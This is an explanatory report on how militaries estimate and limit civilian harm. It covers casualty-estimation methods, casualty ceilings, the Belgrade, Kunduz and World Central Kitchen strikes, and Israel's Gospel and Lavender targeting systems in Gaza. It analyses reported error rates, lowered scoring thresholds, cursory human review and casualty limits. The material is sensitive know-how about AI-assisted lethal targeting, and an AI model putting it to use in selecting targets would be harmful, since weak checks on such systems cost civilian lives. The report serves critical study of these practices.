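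LandScan, another Oak Ridge product, estimates population by area instead of by building. Its global version divides the world into cells of 30 arc-seconds, about one kilometre across at the equator, and spreads census counts among them using data such as land cover and roads. The counts are averaged over 24 hours, so commuters are counted partly at home and partly at work. LandScan HD, which covers selected countries, has cells of about 90 metres. Such grids are suitable for estimating how many people a toxic cloud drifting across a city would affect, but they are too coarse to show which of two neighbouring buildings is full, and a 24-hour average cannot show whether a school is in session.

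### Why war makes the figures unreliable

Using a density table means assuming that a building is being used as usual and is about as full as others of its type. The researchers can test this assumption in a quiet place. In Shoto, a district of Tokyo with 1,414 registered residents, the true number fell between the low and middle estimates. Even there, they found it harder to check non-residential buildings such as shops and offices.

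When families flee a district during a war, the table overestimates how many people remain in its homes and underestimates how many are in the places they flee to. Oak Ridge has separate figures for refugee and displacement settlements, which draw on reports from humanitarian organisations, but these help only if the planner knows the settlement exists. If planners cannot observe who uses a group of tents, under the 2015 instruction they apply the density of poor rural housing, which could be far too low for a crowded camp.

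Sheltering causes a similar error over shorter distances. Several families may move into one solid house, or sleep in a school that the table treats as empty at night. The tables also have no standard way to allow for old data, and researchers judge case by case when an observation is too old to use.

Instead of using the table's figure, planners can directly observe who comes and goes, which the military calls "pattern of life". The instruction encourages this, but observation takes time and aircraft, and a drone cannot see people who stay indoors. In Gaza, Israeli forces used phone data to try to estimate how many civilians were present.

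Defense Daily reports that on 17 March 2017, a US aircraft dropped a bomb of about 500 pounds, with a delayed fuse, on a building in Mosul, Iraq, where two Islamic State snipers were firing at Iraqi troops. The bomb set off explosives that the group had planted there, and more than 100 civilians died. Bad weather had prevented video surveillance for two days. The targeting staff made no informal estimate just before the strike because the threat was urgent and earlier observation had suggested few civilians were likely to be there. The American general who approved the strike did not know about the civilians, and the investigating officer concluded that he would have refused if he had known.

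The method ignores secondary explosions, and nobody had counted the people inside, so a more accurate blast model would not have prevented the deaths. The records conflict on whether anyone had warned of a high risk to civilians. John Emery, a scholar who has written on these estimates, told Defense Daily that the military had been negligent and that the deaths were foreseeable.

### Nobody had checked the estimates against results

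In 2010, a study for the Joint Staff called for comparing casualty estimates with what happened in actual strikes, according to Defense Daily. Eight years later, Just Security's *Civilian Casualties*, co-written by Larry Lewis, one of the researchers on the 2010 study, reported that the estimation method "has never been calibrated with real world data". It proposed a study to find the situations in which estimates were regularly too high or too low. This could also help commanders, because an estimate that is too high may needlessly stop a lawful strike.

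DCiDE is a program for estimating civilian casualties before a strike, and DIEE is its more automated successor. The Pentagon said that statistics on how well these tools reduced civilian casualties were unnecessary and generally impractical. Its spokesman Mike Howard told Defense Daily that civilian casualties had too many causes, including the enemy's conduct, to isolate the effect of one tool. Central Command added that the tools were aids for trained analysts, who had to enter the data themselves.

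Howard has a point about prevention, since nobody can observe how many people would have died if planners had used a different tool. But the researchers were asking whether the predicted numbers matched the actual ones, which requires only a record of both. Lewis replied that the comparison was practical, and necessary because predicted and actual harm differed. He described a systematic problem in which strikes on buildings caused casualties that nobody had anticipated when approving the strikes.

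Some older evidence supports the method. McNeal reported in *The U.S. Practice of Collateral Damage Estimation and Mitigation* that fewer than 1 percent of pre-planned operations that followed the process caused any collateral damage. When damage did occur, the cause was mistaken identification in 70 percent of cases and weapon malfunction in 22 percent. The other 8 percent involved a deliberate decision that the military advantage justified the harm. These figures suggest that careful planning helps, but 92 percent of the known failures came from misidentification or malfunction, which the formula does not try to predict.

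The 1 percent figure is only as reliable as the count of casualties after each strike, and that count was often poor. Just Security points out that the military may see several deaths on video and miss dozens of people under the rubble. Marc Garlasco, a former Pentagon targeting official who later investigated strikes for the United Nations, told Defense Daily that US-led forces had stopped investigating on the ground in Afghanistan in 2015. Without such investigations, he argued, nobody could check the expected deaths against the real ones. If the military calibrated its method with counts that were too low, its predictions would also be too low.

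It is unclear whether anyone has done the calibration since. The Pentagon's action plan of August 2022 set out 133 steps to reduce civilian harm, and the Army began building a shared platform for recording incidents in a standard form, which might have supplied the data. According to the DoD Inspector General (2026), the platform was on track for first use in October 2025, but the Army stopped funding it after officials proposed cutting the programme. The Pentagon had not fully met any of the 11 objectives by the plan's final deadline in September 2025. The Joint Staff disputed this, saying it had completed one of them.

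### The casualty ceiling and its removal

Under the 2015 instruction, a strike whose estimated civilian casualties exceeded the ceiling could still go ahead, but it needed approval from the Secretary of Defense, the President, or someone to whom they had delegated the decision.

Retired Air Force Colonel Peter Gersten, a former deputy commander in the campaign against Islamic State, gave Defense Daily an account of how casualty ceilings began. On 7 October 2001, the first day of the war in Afghanistan, an armed drone found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar leaving his house. A military lawyer objected that the four people around him might be civilians, and Omar escaped. Months later, according to Gersten, Central Command held a conference to agree on ceilings in advance, so that a commander could strike without such a dispute.

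The number varied with the target and the war. It was 30 in Iraq in 2003. For much of the Obama administration it was zero for most targets, until the rules loosened at the end of 2016. Gersten recalled asking Central Command's leader for permission to go as high as 15 and getting it every time. If every request was approved, the review was a weak limit, although having to wake a senior general at night may have discouraged some requests.

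The Pentagon removed ceilings on expected civilian deaths from its doctrine in 2018 because, Howard said, it had not found them "either effective or useful". Gersten thought a fixed number was unsuited to split-second decisions. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued that a ceiling of zero went well beyond what the law required and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

Chris Woods, who directed the monitoring group Airwars, disagreed. He said there was strong evidence that lower casualty ceilings reduced harm because they made commanders think about the people on the ground. His claim is plausible but hard to prove. Recorded civilian casualties in Iraq and Syria rose in 2017, after the rules loosened, but the fighting also moved into the dense cities of Mosul and Raqqa during that period.

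Garlasco thought the ceilings had served little purpose because the estimates behind them were unreliable. That is a better reason to improve the estimates than to drop the ceilings, since commanders still use the same estimates to judge proportionality. The ceilings guaranteed that someone more senior reviewed the strikes with the highest estimates, though they could never replace that judgement. By 2021 officials were discussing whether to bring ceilings back, but it is unclear whether they did.

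## Three strikes where protected status was known but not passed on

A no-strike list protects a building only if the correct record reaches the people who decide to attack it. In Belgrade in 1999, Kunduz in 2015 and Gaza in 2024, somebody on the attacking side knew what was there, but the strike went ahead. Official inquiries blamed people, procedures and failed equipment, and attributed none of the strikes to AI. These cases are a baseline for later ones, because staff were already making such mistakes with maps, radios and unread messages.

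### The Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign over Kosovo, an American B-2 bomber dropped satellite-guided bombs on the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Three people died, according to a press report in the Federation of American Scientists' *May 2000 News* (2000). The bombs worked and the crew hit their assigned target, which planners believed was the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that supported the army.

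George Tenet, then the CIA's director, explained the error to Congress that July in his *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999). He said the CIA had assembled the whole target nomination itself, which it did not normally do. It had the directorate's street address, Bulevar Umetnosti 2, but the military needed precise coordinates. In mid-April, staff tried to find the address on two local maps, from 1989 and 1996, and an American map from 1997. None of the maps marked the directorate or showed the embassy where it then stood.

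An intelligence officer then used intersection and resection, techniques soldiers learn for working out a position from known points. These techniques give only an approximate location and are unsuitable for aiming bombs at a city building. The officer picked the embassy, which was about 300 metres from the real directorate.

Staff checked several databases for embassies, hospitals and other protected sites near the coordinates. China had moved its embassy in 1996, but every database that listed it still had the old address, some four miles away, so the search found no conflict. Satellite images showed no flag or seal. The 1997 map showed an unlabeled building at the new site, according to a Pentagon official in USINFO's *May 10 Background Briefing on China Embassy Bombing*.

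American officials had visited the new embassy several times, and some CIA and Defense Department employees knew where it was. A 1997 intelligence report gave the correct address, but the report was about something else and nobody copied the address into a database. Tenet explained that analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, so they paid little attention to foreign embassies. Managers also tended to cut database work first when resources were tight, and staff found it unrewarding.

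The CIA reviewed the nomination at three meetings, but nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The file contained no warning that the location was uncertain, so reviewers at European Command and the Joint Staff assumed it was accurate. They checked the coordinates on the target sheet against those a mapping analyst had entered in the database. This check was circular, as Tenet said, because two entries based on the same mistake will match and appear to confirm each other.

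John Hamre, the Pentagon's deputy secretary, testified alongside him. Hamre (1999), in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999*, said that officers approving a target did not normally question its location. He thought they would have done so if the file had included the method used to locate it. They did ask about civilian harm, and Hamre said planners had chosen midnight partly so that a nearby sports facility would be empty. This precaution could not help the people in the embassy, because the planners did not know they were there.

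One officer who did not work on targeting questioned the location before the strike. He remembered that the directorate was a block away from the nominated building, and on 4 May he phoned the task force in Naples to say so. That evening he found information that supported him, but he left for a training course before passing it on. On 7 May he learned that the bombing was planned for that night. He called Naples again and heard that the aircraft was already on its way. Officers there said they understood him to mean that the building might not be the headquarters but was still a legitimate directorate site. Recollections of the call differ, and nobody took the problem to a senior manager.

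Some people therefore knew the correct information, and one report contained it. The check for protected sites should have brought it into the decision. A faster search of the databases would not have helped, because they did not contain it. To improve the data, Tenet announced that agencies would report whenever an embassy moved, and that in future wars the United States would ask other governments where their facilities were. He also wanted people who knew a city to look at the images of a target before a strike.

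Hamre told Congress that this was the only such misidentification among more than 900 targets. That rate is low, but the people who made the mistake were not under fire, and several weeks of planning and review failed to catch it. Both men said no one had knowingly targeted the embassy. China did not accept the American apology, and Time's *How Spooks Botched Belgrade Bombing* found the CIA's explanation odd. The detailed public account still comes mostly from the US government, which carried out the strike.

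### How humanitarian notification works

China had no reason to tell the Pentagon its embassy's new address, but aid organisations working in a war often report their positions through a procedure called humanitarian notification or deconfliction. For a fixed site such as a clinic, the organisation sends the details needed for an entry on the no-strike list. For a journey, it sends the route, times, vehicle descriptions and staff phone numbers. The notice goes to a military liaison office, sometimes through the United Nations, and the office acknowledges it.

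The military then has to pass the details to the units along the route before the vehicles reach them. A journey lasts only a few hours, so the military has to pass on any change of plan just as quickly. The organisation can confirm that the liaison office received its notice, but it usually cannot tell whether a pilot or drone operator did.

Notifying an armed force does not create legal protection, and its acknowledgement does not guarantee safety. But a notice affects what an attacker should have known, and checking a notice the force already holds is an easy precaution.

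### The hospital in Kunduz, 2015

Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF, or Doctors Without Borders) ran a trauma hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan. According to the *Summary of the Airstrike on the MSF Trauma Center in Kunduz, Afghanistan*, by the US regional command CENTCOM, MSF had given several American officials the correct coordinates, and these were entered properly in the no-strike database. On 3 October 2015 an AC-130, a gunship that circles its target while firing, attacked the hospital for about half an hour.

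The Taliban had captured Kunduz, and a small American special forces team was helping Afghan troops retake it. The Afghans believed the Taliban were using an Afghan intelligence service compound, about 400 metres from the hospital, as a command post, and they wanted air support against it. The Department of Defense's *Lessons Learned Vignette*, a set of training slides, describes what went wrong on the flight to the compound.

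The gunship took off an hour early with a radio frequency, a call sign and approximate coordinates, which was not unusual because crews could receive the rest in flight. Then the satellite link failed, which cut off the crew's text messaging and video transmission. Someone had emailed the no-strike data to the aircraft but never confirmed that it arrived, according to PBS's *Punishments but no criminal charges in U.S. attack on hospital*.

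Over Kunduz, the crew concluded that someone had fired a missile at them and moved several miles farther out. At that distance and angle, the sensors could not follow the coordinates accurately and pointed at an open field, so the crew asked for a description of the target instead. The American controller on the ground could not see the compound and his video receiver was not working, so he relayed what the Afghan troops told him. The description could have fitted many buildings in the city, including the hospital.

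The crew watched the hospital for more than an hour. They saw several people walking around, none of whom seemed armed, and asked the controller more than once to verify the target. He answered "affirmative", thinking of the intelligence compound. The crew did not know that he couldn't see the compound, and they took him to mean the building on their screens.

That November, General John Campbell, the American commander in Afghanistan, told reporters about two further chances to catch the error. When the aircraft returned to its original orbit, its system pointed to the correct compound, but the crew stayed with the building that matched the description. About a minute before firing, they sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram air base. The headquarters had the no-strike list, but nobody there noticed that the coordinates were on it.

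The crew opened fire at about 2:08 a.m. By CENTCOM's account, MSF began contacting American officials at about 2:19, and the special forces commander on the ground stopped the attack at about 2:38. Military staff spent much of those roughly 19 minutes verifying the report and working out who was firing. CENTCOM judged some of their actions inadequate. Texas Public Radio (2016) reported that MSF maintains the attack lasted more than an hour.

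CENTCOM's investigators counted at least 30 dead and 37 injured. Doctors Without Borders (2016) later put the death toll at 42, including 14 of its staff. CENTCOM cited the higher number but said nobody had independently verified it.

When CENTCOM (2016) released the investigation the following April, it blamed unintentional human errors compounded by process and equipment failures, and said fatigue and high tempo had contributed. Sixteen service members faced possible discipline, and penalties included reprimands and removal from command. Campbell had concluded that some of them broke the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict. None faced criminal charges, and CENTCOM did not consider the strike a war crime, a label it said was typically reserved for intentional acts.

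MSF called the attack a war crime and demanded an independent investigation, according to the Press Herald. Responding to the report, Meinie Nicolai, an MSF president, said that armed groups could not escape responsibility "simply by ruling out the intent" to hit a hospital, PBS reported. Her point is strong under Article 57, because the duty to verify a target applies even to a crew acting in good faith, whatever a court would need to prove for a criminal conviction. CENTCOM wrote that the hospital had no internationally recognised medical symbol that the crew could readily see at night, but MSF has said that it had flags on the roof and was one of the few buildings in the city with its lights on.

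In Kunduz, unlike in Belgrade, the database was correct. The aircrew could not open it, and the ground team did not know that MSF had a hospital in the city. Headquarters had both the database and the aircraft's actual aim point, and should have stopped the strike by comparing them, which is a simple task for software.

CENTCOM reported that the military now loads the no-strike list onto aircraft before take-off and has given MSF's leaders a direct line to the American command centre. Preloading fixes the failure to pass on the list, but it would prevent another strike like Kunduz only if the crew or the computer checks the building in the gunsight against the list. Checking the coordinates the crew had received from the ground would not have prevented the strike, because they were correct and would have passed.

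### The World Central Kitchen convoy in Gaza, 2024

On the night of 1 April 2024, an Israeli drone fired at three cars carrying staff of World Central Kitchen, an American charity that provides meals in disasters and wars. All seven people in the cars died. They had just escorted lorries of food to a warehouse in Deir al-Balah, in central Gaza.

The charity had cleared the journey in advance with the Israeli authorities that coordinate aid. The Israeli army acknowledged this four days after the strike, when it published the findings of an inquiry led by Yoav Har-Even, a retired general. According to the army, the drone team saw a gunman on one of the lorries and then a second gunman. When the cars left the warehouse, a commander assumed that the gunmen were in them and belonged to Hamas. An operator also thought he saw a passenger carrying a rifle, which the army later said was probably a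 bag.

The cars had the charity's logo on their roofs, but Har-Even said the drone's camera could not show it in the dark. In Belgrade and Kunduz, too, the people looking at the images saw no marking they recognised. A painted sign is a poor safeguard against an attacker who watches at night or through a thermal camera, and notification is supposed to make up for this.

The charity had notified the army, and messages had told army officers that the aid workers would leave the warehouse in cars. The liaison office passed this information on towards the brigade, but the officers who directed the strike had not read the messages. Someone in the brigade should have compared the cars on the screen with the convoy plan before approving the first missile. The drone hit the cars one after another within about five minutes, so the brigade had two more chances to check.

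The army called the strike a grave mistake that broke its own procedures. It dismissed a colonel and a major and reprimanded three senior commanders. World Central Kitchen welcomed the admission of fault but said the army could not credibly investigate itself, and called for an independent commission.

One of the dead, Zomi Frankcom, was Australian, and Australia's government asked Mark Binskin, a former chief of its armed forces, to examine the Israeli response. He reported in August 2024 that the army did not appear to have knowingly attacked the charity, but that there had been serious failures to follow procedure. He also found that the convoy had armed local guards, which made it appear to the Israelis that Hamas was involved. His review supports the army's account of its intent, although he depended on Israeli cooperation for much of his evidence.

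The guards make it harder to say what better data would have achieved. If the operators' map had shown the three cars and their route, they could have known whose cars they were without reading a message. But a convoy plan lists only who is supposed to be in a vehicle, and this commander believed that gunmen had got in. Even with the charity's name on the map, he might have concluded that Hamas had taken over its cars.

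## Israel's Gospel and Lavender systems in Gaza

In the first weeks of the war in Gaza, Israeli intelligence staff relied on software to find the thousands of targets they needed. The war began on 7 October 2023, when Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, led an attack on southern Israel in which about 1,200 people died and the attackers took about 250 hostages. Israel responded with an exceptionally heavy bombing campaign.

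Three Israeli tools have drawn the most attention. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) nominates buildings as targets. Lavender scores people on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. "Where's Daddy?" alerts staff when a marked person reaches a particular place, often the family home. Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded that all three are decision-support systems rather than autonomous weapons, because a person decides separately whether to attack.

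Most of what is publicly known about the use of Gospel and Lavender comes from anonymous intelligence officers who spoke to +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian news site, and its Hebrew partner Local Call. The Israeli military disputes much of what the officers said. No independent body seems to have examined the software.

### The Gospel and the supply of buildings

The Israeli air force ran out of targets of military value after three weeks of the 2014 war in Gaza and ten days of the 2021 war, according to *‘A mass assassination factory’*, a November 2023 investigation by +972 Magazine. The army had created a targeting directorate in 2019 to build up a larger stock of targets in advance. The directorate's hundreds of soldiers and analysts combine drone footage, intercepted communications and records of people's movements, according to *Israel’s Targeting AI*, an analysis by the British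 defence institute RUSI.

Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli chief of staff, said that the army had at times produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that the new system produced 100 in a day in 2021. In the first 35 days of the 2023 war, the army attacked 15,000 targets, or about 430 a day, compared with about 140 a day in 2021.

The Gospel merges data from separate sources and suggests buildings or other objects that may be linked to an armed group. In a statement on its data tools, updated in October 2026, the IDF (2024) says an analyst must then examine the basis for each suggestion and decide whether the object is a military objective. An intelligence officer must approve the result. A source who had worked in the directorate described a much quicker process in which staff used a checklist, had no time to look deeply into a target, and felt that superiors judged them by how many targets they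 produced.

On 2 November 2023, the Israeli military said the Gospel used automatic tools "to produce targets at a fast pace", but it later said that the tools cannot generate targets on their own. The two statements are compatible if the military first used "targets" loosely, to mean suggestions that analysts still had to check.

Some of the buildings were "power targets", the army's name for high-rises and public buildings such as universities and banks. They made up 1,329 of the 2,687 targets the army bombed in the first five days. Sources who had worked on such targets said the purpose was to shock civilians into pressuring Hamas, and that half a floor with some link to the group was enough to justify bringing down a tower. The air force's chief of staff said all these attacks had a legitimate military target.

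If the sources are right, a more accurate Gospel would have made little difference. An attack on a correctly identified Hamas office on the tenth floor would still fail the test in Article 52 if destroying the office offered no definite military advantage. The sources said that before this war, army rules allowed such strikes only after the residents had left. +972 Magazine found at least two residential towers that Israeli forces bombed without warning in October 2023.

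### How Lavender scores a person

+972 Magazine's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reports that before October 2023, the Israeli army bombed people in their homes only if they were senior commanders. Staff had to gather evidence of each person's role, find their home address and establish when they were there. After the Hamas attack, the army made every member of Hamas's armed wing a target, whatever their rank. Israeli intelligence had not routinely tracked junior members, so it did not know who most of them were.

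Lavender gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for the likelihood that they are a militant, according to the six officers interviewed for the article. Human Rights Watch thinks that Lavender, or a tool built on the same technology, uses "positive-unlabelled learning". It bases this on a 2023 lecture by an officer of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit, and a book by the unit's commander, Yossi Sariel. In this method, programmers supply records of known militants and a much larger set of records of people whose status is unknown. The software identifies features that the known militants share, then ranks everyone else by how closely they resemble them.

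Software trained this way has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so it may treat a habit common among members as a sign of membership even if many civilians share it. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) describes a different design, in which people write the criteria themselves, so outsiders disagree even about the basic type of model.

Sariel's book gives examples of features that could raise a score, such as sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months and moving house often. Lavender's actual inputs are secret. If they resemble these examples, the war would have made the scores less reliable, because people fleeing bombardment change addresses, lose phones and borrow others.

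The training data may also have caused errors. A source who worked with the data science team said the team used the term "Hamas operative" loosely and included civil defence workers, who carry out rescues, in the training data. A model trained on their phone habits would be more likely to pick out other civilians with similar habits.

### One man, from score to strike

Suppose a rescue worker in Gaza City uses a second-hand phone that once belonged to a Hamas member. The worker and his scores are invented, but the steps follow what officers said about the early weeks of the war.

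Lowering Lavender's threshold can make someone a target even though nothing about him has changed. For example, a rescue worker whose contacts resemble those of known members of armed groups might score 70 when the threshold is 80. If officers lowered the threshold to 65, he would become a target. A senior officer, whom +972 Magazine calls B., said that on days with too few targets, staff attacked "at a lower threshold" under pressure from superiors who shouted for more. B. also said that broader definitions brought in police officers and civil defence staff.

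A person then checks the nomination. B. described spending about 20 seconds on each name and confirming only that the target was male, for example by listening to a voice. The reasoning was that the armed groups have no women, so a woman's voice meant a mistake. This check would catch some errors, but every civilian man would pass it, including the rescue worker.

Automation bias may have played a part, but the officers also said the army had told staff to treat Lavender's output much like an order, with no duty to look at the raw intelligence. One source described a rule that let staff proceed when they were unsure about an individual, because the system was right often enough overall. Such a rule conflicts with the presumption of civilian status.

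An officer then enters the man's details into "Where's Daddy?", which tracks his phone. One source recalled adding about 1,200 names on his own initiative because the number of attacks had dropped. Human Rights Watch confirmed that the military uses a phone-tracking tool for this purpose, but could not confirm how it works. It warned that phone data cannot establish that a particular person is in a particular place. B. said the most common Lavender mistake happened when a target had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger, and the army then bombed that person at home with his family.

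The software sends an alert when the rescue worker's phone reaches his house. Several sources said the army preferred to strike junior members at home, mainly because its surveillance could easily link each person to an address. Most of the civilians in this case are at risk because the strike would hit his home. If eight of his relatives are in the house, the bomb could kill them too, although no military activity takes place there.

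Staff estimate how many civilians are inside the house, often from phone data for the wider neighbourhood, and compare the number with a casualty limit of 15 or 20. An estimate of eight is below either limit, so the strike can go ahead. Three sources said the army used only unguided bombs on junior members, to save expensive ones, and that the unguided bombs usually brought down the whole house.

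Hours may pass between the alert and the bombing. In one case from the article, republished in full by Green Social Thought, staff located a target at home at 8 p.m. and the air force bombed the building at 3 a.m. By then the target had moved his family elsewhere, and two other families with children were in the building.

Afterwards, the air force would report whether the rescue worker's house had collapsed. Sources said that for junior targets the army had dropped its usual check on who had died. Nobody on the Israeli side would then learn that he was a rescue worker or that eight relatives had died with him, so the army could not use the error to improve the next list.

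### What a 10 percent error rate measures

About two weeks into the war, according to the +972 sources, intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred people whom Lavender had marked. They judged that 90 percent had an affiliation with Hamas, and the army then approved wide use of the lists. At its peak, Lavender marked about 37,000 people. If the sample's error rate held for all of them:

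- 37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people marked wrongly
- 37,000 × 0.90 = 33,300 people marked correctly

An article from West Point's Lieber Institute likewise concludes that the system may have misidentified thousands of civilians. That estimate is not a death count, because the army did not strike everyone on the list.

The error rate estimated from the sample is somewhat uncertain. If staff checked 300 people, for instance, the true rate could plausibly be between about 6.6 and 13.4 percent, or roughly 2,400 to 5,000 people on a list of 37,000.

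A bigger problem is that the error rate applies only to the threshold in use when staff drew the sample. Lowering the threshold adds people who look less like known members, so the share of mistakes should rise. This may have happened. +972 Magazine put Israel's estimate of Hamas members in Gaza at about 30,000, fewer than the 33,300 people Lavender would have marked correctly at a 10 percent error rate. The estimate is rough, and Islamic Jihad, a smaller armed group that the list also covered, would explain some of the difference. But it would be remarkable if Lavender had found nearly every member of two secretive organisations, so the longest list probably used a looser definition of membership and had an error rate above 10 percent.

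The rate is also the share of marked people who were wrongly marked, not a civilian's chance of being on the list. Gaza had about 2.3 million residents, so 3,700 mistakes would mean fewer than two in every thousand civilians were wrongly marked. Because civilians vastly outnumber militants, a tool can classify almost every civilian correctly and still produce a target list on which one name in ten is wrong.

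"Affiliation" is also broader than membership of Hamas's armed wing, because Hamas ran Gaza's government, including its police and civil service. If the staff who checked the sample counted a police clerk as affiliated, they would have marked the identification as correct even though the clerk was probably a civilian.

The rate excludes the people around the target. Suppose the army strikes 100 marked people at home, ten of whom are civilians, and each strike also kills ten other civilians in the house. In total, 1,010 civilians die. A perfect list would remove ten of those strikes and save 110 people. The other 900 would still die because the army chose to strike homes and accept ten civilian deaths each time.

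### The ceilings of 15 and 20

The officers +972 interviewed disagreed about how many civilian deaths the army allowed in a strike on a low-ranking militant. One said 20 and another said 15, while B. said the limit fell to five after the first week and then rose again. They said that before the war, the army had not accepted any civilian deaths when it targeted low-ranking militants.

A New York Times investigation, *Israel loosened its rules to bomb Hamas fighters, killing many more civilians* (Kingsley, 2024), later traced the higher figure to a written order. At 1 p.m. on 7 October, the high command authorized mid-ranking officers to risk up to 20 civilian deaths in each strike, including strikes on the lowest-ranking fighters. Israeli rules had four levels, with limits of zero, five, ten and 20 deaths, and the highest became the standard. In earlier conflicts with Hamas, the limit had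 rarely reached ten.

A second order, on 8 October, allowed strikes to endanger up to 500 civilians a day in total. Officials described the limit as a precaution to restrain the campaign. A law professor whom the newspaper consulted thought officers could have read it as a quota. The army dropped the daily limit two days later. Senior generals or politicians approved strikes on a few Hamas leaders although they expected the strikes to endanger more than 100 civilians. From November, the army halved the ceiling for strikes on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat.

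In the US campaign against Islamic State, Peter Gersten had to ask the head of Central Command before a strike that might kill 15 civilians. The Israeli order let mid-ranking officers approve strikes that risked more civilian deaths than that without asking anyone. Several +972 sources said nobody weighed each junior target's value against the expected deaths. If so, the limit on civilian deaths had replaced the proportionality judgement, and officers could accept as many civilian deaths to kill a cook in a Hamas battalion as to kill a rocket engineer.

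The change also affected strikes where there is no sign that software chose the target. In 2014, before striking the home of Shaldan al-Najjar, a commander in Islamic Jihad, Israeli officers phoned two neighbours and dropped a small warning projectile on the roof. Everyone escaped. On 10 October 2023 they struck him at his siblings' home with a one-ton bomb, without warning. According to his brother, 20 members of the family died with him.

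### The military's denial and the later evidence

The Israeli military rejects the central allegations. In a reply printed in full in The Guardian's *Israel Defence Forces’ response to claims about use of ‘Lavender’ AI database* (2024), it said it uses no AI system that identifies terrorists or tries to predict whether someone is one. It called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives eligible for attack. It also denied any policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes, and said a clear majority of its munitions were precision-guided.

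Under the procedure in the longer IDF statement, a trained analyst must always identify the target, and cannot rely solely on a Gospel suggestion or a Lavender entry. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification. An operational commander then weighs the advantage and civilian harm expected from that particular strike before deciding whether to carry it out. The military says that standing orders forbid approving strikes by category. It also says that Hamas endangers civilians by operating from homes, hospitals and schools.

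Part of the Israeli military's denial to the Guardian is hard to reconcile with the Unit 8200 lecture. The officer described software that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants, and said his team ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the final decisions. The denial could still be accurate if Lavender is a database and a separate program produces the scores.

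On the remaining points, the military mostly describes its rules, while the anonymous officers describe what their units did. Both accounts could be true, because staff under pressure may not have followed the written rules. The six officers' accounts also cannot establish what happened in every unit. Kingsley's investigation offers broader evidence because it drew on dozens of military records and more than 100 soldiers and officials, though most of these people were also anonymous.

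| Reported claim | Evidence from outside +972's sources | Military's position |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender lists suspected militants | 16 soldiers and officials told Kingsley about such databases | Confirms the database, denies that it is a target list |
| Some staff treated a Lavender entry as enough | Three officers told Kingsley so; others described stricter checks | Denies that this was policy and says superiors would have overruled it |
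| Officers could risk up to 20 civilians per strike | Kingsley's team verified the order with officers who knew it | Accepts that its rules changed, says they remained lawful |
| Software signals when a target is at home | Human Rights Watch confirmed a tool with this function | Does not mention it in either statement |
| 37,000 names, 10 percent errors, 20-second checks | None published, it seems | Denies relying on the tools without independent checks |

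The best-known numbers are the least well supported. Four officers gave the figure of 37,000, and only B. described the 20-second check. The evidence for the ceiling of 20 is much stronger. Kingsley also found that verification varied between units. Some officers confirmed a person as a militant only after hearing them talk about their role in Hamas's armed wing, a much stricter test than checking for a man's voice.

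### Whether the tools can improve precision

The military argues that the tools prevent mistakes, because analysts who can see all the relevant intelligence at once are less likely to miss something. It told the Washington Post that "these tools have minimised collateral damage", according to the NZ Herald. B. defended the tools because he trusted a statistical system more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier, as many of his colleagues had.

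Both arguments are reasonable. People also misidentify targets, as they did in Belgrade and Kunduz. Nobody has published an error rate for Israeli analysts working without Lavender, so a rate of 10 percent might be better or worse than theirs. A merged file could also expose a contradiction, such as an address the target left a year ago, if somebody had time to read it.

According to Kingsley's investigation, some technology did make strikes more careful. Officers sometimes hacked a target's phone to hear who was nearby, and could work out which floor he was on. They also traced the phones of the building's other residents, which could take more than an hour. Early in the war, they often skipped these steps for junior militants because the faster tools had produced more candidates than staff had time to check.

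RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* similarly concluded in 2024 that AI could refine targeting but that Israel seemed to have used it more for speed than for accuracy. Senior Israeli commanders debated whether the recommendations received enough scrutiny and whether the emphasis on AI had weakened other intelligence work, according to The Jerusalem Post's summary of the Washington Post report.

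Newer language software has also introduced errors. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain* in August 2026, Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, described one reported in an Associated Press investigation. By her account, a program translating intercepted Arabic rendered a word for "payment" as "payload", which put people on a target list. Someone caught that mistake. A reviewer who sees only the translation cannot notice such an error, so the check has to include someone who reads or hears the original.

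In August 2025, +972 Magazine reported that a classified Israeli database listed about 8,900 militants killed by that May, which implied that at least 83 percent of the dead were civilians. Common Dreams reported that the military confirmed the database existed but disputed the figures. The percentage would be too high if the database missed some dead militants. It also covers the whole war, including ground fighting, so it does not measure how much Lavender or the Gospel contributed to civilian deaths. Still, it makes the claim of minimal harm harder to accept without data from the military.

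### How schools and hospitals became targets

Much less is public about Israel's lists of sensitive sites than about the American no-strike list, but in October 2023 the military showed journalists a digital map of Gaza that labelled hospitals, mosques and shelters. Kingsley found that after 7 October officers still needed a senior commander's permission to strike a target too close to a school or health facility, and that commanders regularly gave it.

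For known schools and hospitals, the main issue was how the military decided that they had lost their protection. In June 2025, The Guardian's *Israeli strikes on Gaza schools used as civilian shelters* reported that the army had begun to classify some schools, hospitals and municipal buildings as "heavy centres", places where it believed militants were operating among civilians. Three military sources said that commanders had authorised strikes on them even when only low-ranking militants were present and civilians were likely to die. Strikes had hit at least six school buildings in the preceding months, with more than 120 reported deaths, and the army had marked four more as potential targets.

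The following month, +972 Magazine and Local Call described a special cell that systematically identified schools as "centres of gravity" in order to bomb them. The phrase may be another translation of the same Hebrew term. None of these accounts establishes whether the Gospel nominated the schools. Whoever creates such a category, it changes how officers use the data, because a label that once led them to seek higher approval now helps them find the building as a target.

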